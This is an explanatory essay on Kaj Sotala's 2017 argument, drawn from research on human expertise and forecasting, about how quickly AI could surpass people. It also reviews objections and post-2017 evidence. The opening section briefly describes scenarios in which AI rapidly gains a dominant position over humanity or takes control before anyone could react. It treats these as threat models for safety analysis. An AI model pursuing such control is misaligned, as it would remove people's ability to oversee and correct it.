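# Kaj Sotala's 2017 argument from human expertise to the speed of AI takeoff

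## The dispute over takeoff speed and the research on human experts

In his 2017 *Physica Scripta* paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala asked how far artificial intelligence could surpass people and how quickly. Lacking a theory of how machines gain ability, he reasoned from what psychologists know about how people become experts. He concluded that the world's unpredictability sets real limits on any intelligence, but that AI could still improve substantially on the human level, and that nobody can rule out its doing so fairly quickly.

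That wording comes from the revised manuscript Sotala resubmitted after peer review. In the pre-review preprint of the same title, Sotala (2016) put the point more strongly, writing that it remained plausible that AI systems would become major or even dominant actors within "mere days or weeks".

Takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it, and takeoff speed refers to how long this takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence, the end point of takeoff, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains of interest. Speed matters because it determines how much people could learn along the way. If takeoff lasted several decades, developers and governments could watch each generation of systems, see what went wrong and change course. But an AI system might become powerful enough to take control before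 anyone could react if takeoff lasted only a few weeks, so people would have to rely on safeguards already in place.

Sotala considered two questions: how much more capable than people AI can become, and how easily, in time and resources, it could acquire superhuman capability. Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in 2008, thought a fast leap possible, and both sketched scenarios in which AI rapidly gains a dominant position over humanity. Other writers doubted it. Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence argued that the complexity of the world limits prediction, while Bill Hibbard and Sebastian Benthall argued that intelligence also depends on resources and knowledge. Sotala observed that a limit on prediction does not settle either question, because people may be well below the limit and the climb from below human level to above it may still be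 short.

Sotala came to the subject from cognitive science. He wrote the paper while a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, a nonprofit now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. He has also done research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the early writing on takeoff originated. *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute, describes another of his projects from the same period, on whether AI systems could learn concepts the way people do. The 2017 paper relies on a similar comparison between human and machine learning.

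### Capability as prediction

To compare AI with people, Sotala needed a measure that applies to both. He used the definition of AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Other definitions list particular abilities, such as the reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience named in a statement signed by 52 psychologists. Legg and Hutter argued that their definition already covers these abilities, because people use them all to reach goals, and that it also allows for minds that reach their goals by other means.

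In their formal version, an agent acts in discrete steps, at each step choosing an action and receiving an observation and a reward. Its intelligence is the reward it can collect across all possible environments, weighted by a universal distribution, which gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. No agent could know in advance which actions bring reward in every environment, so it has to learn, and it forgoes reward while it does. This leads to the interpretation Sotala builds on, in which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can learn, from as few observations as possible, to predict which of its actions will bring the most reward.

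The first question then becomes, more precisely, how much better than people AI could become at learning, from small amounts of data, which actions best further its goals. Sotala explicitly assumes that human expertise in any field also amounts to predicting which actions further one's goals. Without this assumption, evidence about firefighters and chess players would have no clear bearing on machines.

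Defining capability this way is useful because it directly addresses Anderson and Lawrence's doubts, which are about prediction. It also narrows the inquiry. Bostrom had distinguished a speed superintelligence, which thinks faster than people, from a collective one, which is made up of many smaller intellects, and a quality one, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Sotala's definition fits the quality kind best. A machine that thought exactly as a competent person does, only much faster, might transform an industry but still need as many observations as that person to learn something new.

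### How experts decide

Ideally, Sotala wrote, a theory from AI research would explain how a system acquires such capabilities. The field had no precise theory, so he turned to research on human experts.

The main idea Sotala took from the psychology of expertise is that experts owe their skill to the right mental representations. Anders Ericsson, the best-known researcher on expert performance, applied the term to any mental structure that corresponds to something the brain is thinking about, such as the picture many people see when somebody mentions the Mona Lisa. A specialist's representations contain much more. They let a surgeon or a pilot know what a situation means, what to expect, what to aim for and which steps lead there. Novices lack these representations, so they have to reason their way to an answer, and they often still do badly because they cannot tell which facts matter.

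The evidence for this view began with chess. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein describe the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered them. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

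Gary Klein, one of the two authors, found something similar among fire crew commanders. He and his colleagues wanted to know how commanders chose well without time to compare options systematically. Most commanders thought of only one option, which was usually enough, though the researchers had guessed they would weigh two. Klein called the process recognition-primed decision-making.

The process starts when the commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, such as an ordinary garage fire. Recognising it gives him the goals that make sense, the cues to watch, an expectation of what should happen next, and the typical ways of responding. The most plausible response comes to mind first. He then uses mental simulation, imagining the response to see whether it would work in this building with this fire. If it would, he acts. If he sees a flaw, he amends the plan, and if he cannot easily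 amend it, he simulates the next most plausible response.

In an unfamiliar situation, the expert has to simulate how things could have reached this point as well as what each action would do. Sotala gives the example of a firefighter planning a difficult rescue, who pictures the harness attached at different places on the victim's body and judges whether the strain would be dangerous. The accuracy of this judgement depends on the firefighter's knowledge of harnesses and bodies, so simulation relies on mental representations too. Sotala mostly describes simulation as a way to handle unfamiliar cases, whereas Kahneman and Klein describe commanders using it to check even a routine choice. This small difference suggests that recognition and simulation work together more closely than dividing expertise into two parts implies.

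Klein's best-known case, as Sotala retells it, concerns a lieutenant whose crew was fighting a kitchen fire in a one-storey house. They sprayed water on the fire with little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later, the floor they had been standing on collapsed into a burning basement he had not known about. He at first put his decision down to extrasensory perception, but a more ordinary explanation emerged in a later interview. He had unconsciously compared the scene with the kitchen fires he knew, and it did not match. The fire had not responded to water as a kitchen fire should, the room was far too hot for a small fire, and the house was too quiet for a fire that hot. Sotala suggests that, given more time, the lieutenant might have worked out that the fire had started below.

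One rescue, reconstructed afterwards, is weak evidence, and Kahneman and Klein warn that people cannot be relied on to explain their own decisions accurately. They also describe stronger evidence from a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care. These nurses could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified a set of cues, some of which were absent from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings. Kahneman and Klein both accept Simon's view that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition."

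### When practice produces skill

People build mental representations by trying things and seeing what happens. This feedback is essential, because someone who practices without it may keep repeating the same mistakes. Sotala notes that in some professions, experienced practitioners are not much better than beginners because they get too little feedback from their work.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used this kind of difference to explain a long-standing disagreement in psychology. Decision-making researchers thought poorly of experts, while cognitive scientists admired them. Shanteau pointed out that the two groups had studied different people. Decision-making researchers had looked mainly at fields that deal with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and cognitive scientists had looked mainly at static fields such as physics. His review sorted professions by how well their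 experts perform.

| Performance of experts | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, astrologers, student admissions officers, court judges, behavioural researchers, counsellors, personnel selectors, parole officers, polygraph judges, intelligence analysts, stockbrokers |
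| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Sotala explains the pattern by comparing weather forecasters with intelligence analysts. A forecaster does the same task every day, uses the same criteria, and soon learns whether the forecast was right. Formal tools help the forecaster work out why a forecast failed. An analyst may get a new kind of problem each time, with different clues, so lessons from one case may not apply to the next. Many of the questions involve culture and politics, which are harder to analyze objectively, and the analyst may never learn whether the answer was right.

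Sotala's version of the table omits the professions in the bottom row, which have mixed records. Kahneman and Klein think such records are typical. An auditor may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at detecting fraud, and even weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. People are skilled at particular tasks more than at whole occupations, so any claim that AI will master "medicine" or "law" calls for caution.

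Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition and Klein had spent his documenting its successes, so they expected to disagree. But they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The field must have high validity, meaning that cues an observer can identify have stable links to later events or to the results of possible actions. The expert must also have had a proper chance to learn those links through prolonged practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. When both conditions are met, people with enough talent will develop skill. An expert's feeling of confidence does not substitute for either condition.

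An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. Poker and warfare qualify because good choices reliably raise the odds of success, even though any one of them may fail. Firefighting and medicine qualify fairly well. Predicting the price of a single share does not, and neither does long-range political forecasting, at which Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein ask what the twentieth century would have been like had the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can know how. However, Sotala cites later work by Tetlock in which forecasts of geopolitical events were reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead, with accuracy falling towards chance at three to five years.

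People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the case of an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

One of their conclusions, which Sotala leaves out of his list of what they agreed on, bears directly on machines. Simple statistical formulas often beat people where cues are weak. In a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, formulas did better than clinicians in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in only 8. The formulas captured faint regularities and applied them the same way every time. A machine may therefore make some progress in a field where human intuition achieves very little, though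 the gain in those studies came mostly from consistency and the formulas were still often wrong.

Ericsson had argued that differences between experts and everyone else largely reflect a lifetime of deliberate practice, meaning structured activity designed to improve performance. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) tested this in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* by pooling 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The average correlation between accumulated practice and performance was 0.35. Differences in practice therefore accounted for about 12% of the differences in performance (0.35 squared), though the share varied widely between fields.

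| Field | Share of differences explained by practice | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 1,291 |
| Music | 21% | 1,259 |
| Sports | 18% | 2,633 |
| Education | 4% | 5,631 |
| Professions | Less than 1% | 321 |

Sotala uses the study only for its finding that practice matters more in more predictable activities. Practice explained 24% of the differences in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an in-flight emergency. This fits what Kahneman and Klein say about validity.

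These figures concern differences between people who have practised, so a small share for practice does not mean that a doctor could do without training. The result for professions rests on only seven correlations. The share also depended on how practice was measured. It was 20% when researchers interviewed people about their past, but only 5% when participants or a computer logged the hours as they went. The argument with Ericsson's school continued, and Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald were still asking in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020) whether his view is testable at all.

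Even in games, where practice mattered most, it explained only about a quarter of the differences in performance. Macnamara and colleagues cite a study of chess players of master strength whose accumulated practice ranged from slightly more than 3,000 hours to more than 23,000. Some people seem to gain far more from an hour of practice than others.

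## Sotala's case that AI could surpass human experts quickly

In its strongest form, the argument Sotala makes in the revised manuscript has six steps.

1. Experts and learning machines both succeed by finding the few cues that matter. Models roughly like an expert's mental representations would therefore be enough for superhuman ability, if AI could use them better or acquire them faster than people do.
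2. People can simulate only a handful of interacting factors. AI could handle more and follow several lines of inquiry at once.
3. The best human forecasters are much more accurate than the rest without weighing vastly more factors, so even modestly larger simulations might bring large gains.
4. People differ greatly in how fast they learn, and biology limits how far human intelligence can go. AI need not share those limits, so it could learn faster and from less data.
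5. Recorded material supplies much of the feedback that learning requires, so AI would not always have to wait for the world to respond.
6. AI could master mathematics and programming first and use them to write better algorithms, which would help with everything else.

Sotala's argument does not require an AI to have perfect foresight. He agrees that no AI could make a single plan covering every contingency. He compares a capable AI to a strong game player, who cannot work out a win from the first move but adapts to each new position better than a novice does.

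### From experts to machines

No mind can examine every possibility, so people and machines have to exploit regularities. In Klein's account, an expert has learned the smallest set of cues that shows how to act. Programmers once had to choose a machine's cues by hand, but deep-learning systems discover useful features of the data largely on their own. Sotala sees this as a major reason for their success. He also compares an expert's sense of good performance to the way deep reinforcement learning systems learn from rewards. A diver learns how a good dive feels and aims for that feeling. Similarly, the system learns to estimate how valuable a situation is and acts to bring about valuable ones.

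Sotala's claims about this resemblance became more modest during review. In the preprint, he expected AI systems to develop roughly human-like representations, because experts' representations are in a sense the optimal solution. In the revised manuscript, he conceded that existing systems had much more limited models than people do, and that future models would probably differ from human ones too. He argued only that some would be similar, since a system gains nothing from using more data than a correct decision requires. He also assumed that a superintelligence would depend at least partly on such models, because nobody had offered a serious alternative account of expertise.

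That is weak support for a claim about all future AI, but Sotala only needs to establish a possibility. He deliberately sets aside models better than human ones. If human-like models are enough, better ones can only strengthen his case.

### Larger simulations

Klein estimated that people's mental simulations involve about three causal factors and six transitions from one state to the next, and he suspected that working memory sets the limit. Even a simulation this small can be useful. Klein describes a professor who used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. Less sophisticated experts could name only inflation and unemployment, built no simulation, and mostly followed their ideology.

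The professor wrongly expected the government to close unproductive plants as ruthlessly as it had said it would. Sotala suggests that adding the government's caution as a fourth factor might considerably improve the next prediction. Improving predictions this way may be harder than it sounds, because someone who adds a factor after every miss can explain past cases very well and still get the next one wrong.

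Computer models already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables, though combining different kinds of model flexibly would take much more computing power. Sotala also warns that human working memory is different from a computer's memory. Adding memory to a computer that simulated a human brain would not let the simulated person keep more in mind. People with a large working memory may simply be better at telling relevant from irrelevant information. AI would therefore need better algorithms as well as more hardware.

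AI might also explore several possibilities at once. To show how people explore them, Sotala uses the example of Bill Flack, one of the "superforecasters". These were the most accurate volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a university-based team that won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Flack had to estimate the chance that tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. He first established that detectable traces could survive in a body for years, then considered how they might have got there. Israel or a Palestinian enemy might have poisoned Arafat, or somebody might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. For each possibility, Flack asked what else would have to be true. A person has to pursue these branches one by one while keeping the main question in mind, whereas an AI system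 could give each branch its own process and have another process combine the findings.

To show how this might work, Sotala adapts LIDA, a computer model of the human mind. In LIDA, small pieces of code, each meant to draw attention to some piece of information, form coalitions that compete. The winning coalition's information goes to the whole system, which then chooses a single action. Sotala imagines instead letting every coalition above some threshold proceed. For example, to predict whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production, an AI could use one stream of attention to study the country's finances and another to study oil prices. The streams would share findings through common memory, and a supervising stream would divide resources between them. Sotala offers this as an illustration and does not claim that AI would work this way.

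### What the forecasting tournament supports

Sotala's main evidence that better simulation is useful came from the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, when volunteers estimated the probability of 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five elite teams of "superforecasters".

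The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For each possible outcome, they squared the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), then added up the squares. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. A forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time will average 0.32, while one who always says 50% will score 0.5.

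According to Sotala, superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for other participants, and had improved to 0.07 by the end of the second. A forecaster who was always equally confident, and right exactly that often, would need to be about 85% sure to score 0.25 and about 96% sure to score 0.07. Superforecasters did not improve that much in a year, which would have been extraordinary. Sotala took the first-year scores from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, and the 0.07 from Mellers and colleagues, who report it as the average for forecasts made in the last week before a question closed, when much of the uncertainty had usually gone. The full second-year scores, for questions that stayed open at least a month, are as follows.

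| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Regular teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Regular teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters had a large lead at every stage. Their forecasts in a question's first week were about as accurate as untrained individuals' forecasts in its last week. This fits Sotala's other claim, that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did better than other participants looking 100 days ahead. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) traces that comparison to *Superforecasting*, where it covers all four years of the tournament. Kokotajlo cautioned that the ratio might not hold for other kinds of question, since information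 about the weather goes out of date in days and information about the climate lasts for decades.

Luck does not explain the superforecasters' lead either. If it did, they would be expected to do worse the year after they were selected, but Mellers and colleagues found no such decline. Kokotajlo reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

It is less clear why they did so well. Sotala thinks they probably did not consider vastly more factors than other participants, because at least some of them spent only a few hours a day on a great many questions. He takes this as a good sign for AI, since it would mean that slightly larger simulations can produce much better predictions. But it fits equally well with the number of factors having little to do with their success.

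Several other factors could explain why superforecasters did better. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 on regular teams, so they may have won partly by following the news and revising their estimates. They also worked with other excellent forecasters. Sotala uses the advantage of regular teams over individuals as a rough guide to what parallel thinking can add, and puts it at 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. He presents the second-year range as the result at the end of the year, but it comes from the first week of questions. In the last week, the advantage was 0.08 to 0.10, which supports his argument slightly better. But team members also encouraged one another and received extra training in working together, so parallel thinking was not the only difference.

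Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used the tournament data to study why accuracy improved. They give the example of a forecaster predicting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. Without further information, the right forecast is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 0% or 50%, and this variation comes from real information. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise. One who wrongly believes that the coin favours heads is biased. The researchers found that training, teamwork and grouping the best performers together all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. According to a 2023 presentation from the business school INSEAD, training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while the other two also affected bias and information.

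This weakens Sotala's inference without refuting it. Larger simulations should help mainly by drawing on more information, and some of the superforecasters' advantage did come from using more information. But if most of it came from steadier judgement, their success is poor evidence that larger simulations help. AI could also be steadier than people, as the simple statistical formulas that outperformed clinicians were, but this gain is limited because noise cannot fall below zero.

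Kokotajlo describes another result that suggests accurate forecasting may not need large simulations. The project taught its forecasters a set of principles and asked them to note which ones they used. Only one, looking at how often similar events had happened before, was significantly associated with greater accuracy. This takes very little simulation, but Kokotajlo points out that questions with good precedents may simply be easier.

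For some events, every forecasting method did badly. One question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, in line with how often such clashes occur, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained individuals, who scored 1.31.

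### Learning faster

Simulations depend on the quality of their models, so Sotala also asks how quickly AI could acquire good ones. He first considers why some people learn faster than others, citing a study in which children learning a musical instrument progressed faster if they already played another. The researchers thought this was partly because these children could read music automatically, which left their working memory free for the new instrument. Some children also made far fewer mistakes the second time they played a piece, while slower learners seemed not to notice or not to remember their mistakes. Sotala infers that AI with better counterparts of working memory and attention could master more complicated things at once and from fewer examples.

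He then asks whether the benefits of intelligence run out near the top of the human range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able people identified between 1972 and 1997. Sotala compares the least able quarter of participants within the top 1% of ability with the most able quarter.

| Outcome | General population | Bottom quarter of the top 1% | Top quarter of the top 1% |
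|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | about 1% | 20% | 32% |
| Tenure at a top-50 US university | not given | 0.4% | 3% |
| Patent | 1% | 3.8% | 7.5% |

In a group selected for ability at the level of one person in 10,000, 19% held patents. Ability is therefore still associated with achievement at the very top, which counts against the idea that people have already reached the point where more intelligence stops helping.

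These correlations cannot show what happens beyond the human range. They also cannot show whether returns to ability are already shrinking, because dividing people into quarters ranks them without measuring how much more able one group is than another. Doctorates and patents are indirect measures of learning speed, since they also depend on families, schools and personal interests. Where people compete for a fixed number of posts, a small advantage in ability can produce a large difference in results. Most importantly for AI, a correlation between working memory and learning in people does not show that giving a machine more working memory would make it learn faster.

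Cognitive ability was also only one of several predictors of accuracy in the forecasting tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the participants, lists political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork as others.

Sotala's more general argument, which does not rest on these correlations, is that biological constraints limit human intelligence. The size of the birth canal limits the size of the brain, and the brain's demand for energy limits its number of cells. Neurons signal slowly and somewhat unreliably, and as a brain grows, wiring takes up more of its volume. These constraints have no evident connection to the point at which more intelligence stops being useful, so it would be a coincidence if the two fell at the same level. This is a good reason to doubt that humans are at that point, but it does not show how far above us it is. Sotala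 allows that the returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along, while remaining large enough for evolution to keep selecting for more of it.

AI might also learn to predict things that people find unpredictable. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorological theory gave forecasters reliable cues, so whether a field has high validity depends partly on who is studying it. Sotala thinks the behaviour of individuals could become predictable in the same way. Software could already judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could.

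### Learning from records, and mathematics first

Sotala argues that much of the feedback AI would need for learning already exists. This matters because faster learning would make little difference if AI had to wait months for the result of each action. Chess players, for example, spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They predict a grandmaster's next move, look it up, and, if they were wrong, try to work out what they missed. People can keep up this demanding study only for limited periods, but AI with enough computing power could do it constantly and with many games at once. The Go program AlphaGo learned by studying human games and playing against itself.

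A computer can simulate chess and Go perfectly because their rules are exact. Human behaviour has no exact rules, so an AI system has to check its predictions against outside data. Sotala thinks online videos, forums, mailing lists and social media could provide plenty, but accepts that some fields, such as physics, would probably require new experiments. Online data should work well for predicting what people will do, but less well for the ability Sotala set out to measure, which is predicting which of one's own actions will best further one's goals. Records usually don't show what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

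He suggested that AI could start with fields that need little interaction with the outside world, such as mathematics and software security. Mathematicians know many methods and results and recognise which might apply to a new problem. The theorem-proving programs of the time could often identify which steps were valid but not which were worth taking. Sotala thought deep reinforcement learning might supply the missing intuition if a system had enough worked proofs to learn from. Greater skill in mathematics and programming would then help AI write software that made better use of its hardware, allowing larger simulations without waiting for new chips.

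Sotala concludes that AI has a reasonable chance of substantially outperforming people in many fields, and that the speed depends on how quickly algorithms and hardware improve. Growth could be very fast if moving beyond roughly human level required only scaling up, with larger simulations and more streams of attention, rather than new ideas.

Research on human expertise cannot establish whether that condition holds, and the other evidence Sotala cites is mixed. He borrows two observations from Yudkowsky about the evolution of the human brain. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so large gains in intelligence do not always require enormous hardware increases. But if a bigger brain had been enough, evolution would probably have produced human intelligence much sooner, because brain size can change quickly under selection. The step from chimpanzees to humans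 therefore seems to have required better algorithms too. Larger simulations may also require better algorithms, if a person's working memory depends on how well the brain selects what is relevant.

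## The objections and the evidence since 2017

Sotala's main critics doubt that AI could far surpass people soon after matching them, though they do not deny that it could match them. AI's record since 2017 is much better evidence about how fast machines can learn than about how far into the future any mind can predict.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Lawrence, who works on machine learning, argues that nobody can simulate the world exactly, so every forecaster has to use a simplified version, which introduces errors that grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. Past a certain point the errors swamp the forecast, and more computing power stops helping. Anderson similarly argues, in Sotala's summary, that possibilities multiply so quickly that evaluating them takes exponentially more resources.

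If a forecast starts with a small error e that doubles every d days, and becomes useless once the error reaches E, it lasts d × log₂(E/e) days. Halving the initial error adds only d days, however good the forecast already was. If errors double every two days, a forecaster who measures everything a thousand times more precisely can forecast about 20 days further ahead. Weather forecasters face roughly this problem, because they have few measurements compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary.

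Sotala replies that people may be well below any such limit, and Lawrence largely shares this view. He expected progress to level off far above the human level, and he noted that machines were already far better than people at predicting the weather. He disagreed with Bostrom mainly about how such a machine would behave. He thought an intelligent system that cannot foresee the result of an action should often hold back, whereas Bostrom's machines pursue a fixed goal with great confidence. This is a good objection to stories in which AI relies entirely on one long plan. It has less force against Sotala, who expects a capable AI to revise its plans as events happen.

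The superforecasters' lead over other participants also suggests that most people are some way from the limit of what can be predicted. Superforecasters saw 300 days ahead as well as others saw 100. If errors in political forecasts doubled every 10 days, for example, this would have required information about a million times more precise, which they did not have. So either most participants used what they knew poorly, or political uncertainty grows far more slowly than the sceptics' argument requires.

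It is harder to judge how much AI could improve on the superforecasters. Sotala points out that they distinguished a 3% chance from a 4% chance, and that their forecasts became less accurate when rounded to the nearest 5%. He suggests that AI able to weigh more considerations could make even finer distinctions. That alone would improve accuracy very little, since if the true chance of an event is 3%, forecasting 4% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0002.

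Rare, momentous events are a more serious problem. The writer Nassim Taleb argued that such "black swans" drive much of history, and superforecasters have shown no ability to predict events like the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sotala borrows Tetlock and Gardner's answer that the consequences may be much easier to foresee once the event has happened. After the attacks, forecasters could sensibly estimate whether the United States would threaten military action if the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden, and whether the Taliban would comply. An AI that understood people's typical reactions could therefore respond well to a shock it had not foreseen, although the shock might ruin its earlier plans.

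AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* discusses chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. If a system is proven to be chaotic, then intelligence must bring diminishing returns there, because nobody can reliably make most predictions about its future. The statistics of its behaviour may still be predictable. An insurer, for example, can set prices without knowing the date of the next storm. A superintelligence could be better than people at this kind of statistical prediction.

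Prediction also matters less to someone who can intervene. A good pinball player can keep the ball within reach of the flippers without being able to predict where it will be after a dozen bounces. In the arithmetic above, an agent that can correct its course every day only needs to forecast one day ahead. But it also needs access to the controls, which no amount of intelligence guarantees.

Lawrence returned to the subject in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026). In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could foresee everything because it knew all of nature's laws and the position of every object, and could do the necessary calculations. Lawrence asks whether the laws, the data or the computation might be irreducible. A computation is irreducible if it has no shortcut, so the only way to learn the outcome is to work through every step. He also asks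 whether proving any of the three irreducible would show that an intellect like Laplace's is impossible, and says he does not know.

Even a proof that Laplace's intellect is impossible would not refute Sotala's argument, because an AI can predict far better than people without coming close to that intellect. The limits on prediction are real, but the sceptics haven't shown that they are near the human level. A better test would be to give AI systems and superforecasters the same questions at one month, six months and two years. Sotala's case would be stronger if the AI systems kept their advantage at the longer horizons. If everyone's accuracy fell towards chance at the same rate, Lawrence's limit would seem close to the human level.

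### Learning without waiting for the world

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, gave a different reason to expect a slow takeoff. Following the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, he argued that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as resources, and that a system has to interact with the world to gain knowledge, which takes time however fast the system thinks. He added that the first human-level systems would be hard to hide, because people would notice their interactions and use of resources, and other AI would be good at detecting them. Sotala acknowledged that other AI systems might detect and react to a general AI, but left this outside the scope of his paper.

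Sotala replied to Hibbard that recorded material can supply much of the feedback, and that AI could start with the fields that need least interaction. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues against Bostrom that how quickly an AI can absorb data matters less than how long it takes to produce a more capable version of the AI. This objection also applies to Sotala's argument. A system might read everything ever written about chemistry in a week and still be no better at learning than before.

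Progress in mathematics has gone much as Sotala hoped. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a program that checks proofs with deep reinforcement learning, as he had wanted. Together with a separate geometry system, it solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That was enough for a silver medal. A year later, AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, enough for gold.

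Mathematics suits AI, as chess suits human learners, because it gives quick and unambiguous feedback. A proof-checking program can reject a faulty step at once. In a footnote to the revised manuscript, Sotala observed that fields with clear, objective standards were the easiest for the AI methods of his day to master, and practically the only ones they could truly master.

Developers also run teams of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. These teams resemble the parallel streams of attention that Sotala sketched. Often one agent divides up the problem and assigns the parts, as his supervising stream would. Sotala noted that an airliner or an operating system is already too complicated for any one person to understand, but that human forecasting teams lose much of the advantage of working in parallel, because every member has to read the same background material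 and can share ideas only as fast as people read and write. Agents read and write much faster, although each still has to take in the shared material. A team of agents helps more when the problem splits into parts that can be checked separately, as a long proof does but a political forecast rarely does.

Fields that depend on experiments are a harder test of Sotala's argument. In a 2020 competition, the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods. It learned from existing records, as Sotala expected, but it could learn quickly because scientists had already spent about half a century working out the roughly 170,000 protein structures in those records. Hibbard's objection still applies where no such records exist.

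AI research needs experiments too, because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works better. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%.

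This is an early case of what Sotala had in mind: AI improving the software behind AI. It worked where a quick automatic test could distinguish better programs from worse ones. A new way of training a large model takes much longer to judge. This is a weak point in Sotala's sequence, in which AI masters mathematics and programming and then uses them to write better algorithms. He was right that AI could go a very long way in mathematics with little outside interaction. But finding better algorithms for AI takes experiments as well as proofs, so Hibbard's delay also affects the step that is supposed to speed up everything else. The delay may be modest, because experiments on computers are much quicker than experiments on patients or particles, but its length depends on how much computing power each experiment needs.

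### Resources, growth and new ideas

Hibbard also argued that limited resources would keep an AI's hardware and efficiency from growing explosively. He expected that only a few institutions would be able to afford the first human-level AI, and that the winner of the race to build it would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, so a new system would have little spare capacity to exploit. Sebastian Benthall likewise argued, in a 2017 paper responding to Bostrom, that bottlenecks outside the algorithm limit self-improvement.

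Hibbard also drew on the brains of mammals, as Sotala had drawn on those of chimpanzees and humans. The number of steps needed to cross the network of neurons stays at about 2.6 across a ten-thousandfold range of brain sizes. Larger brains manage this by giving each neuron more connections, so if AI works the same way, adding neurons will take steadily more resources. That assumption is very uncertain, because AI could rely on models like an expert's without copying the brain's wiring. Hibbard himself described a feedback loop with the opposite effect, in which more intelligence earns more money, which buys more intelligence. That loop could run for years, though only as fast as companies can sell things and build computers.

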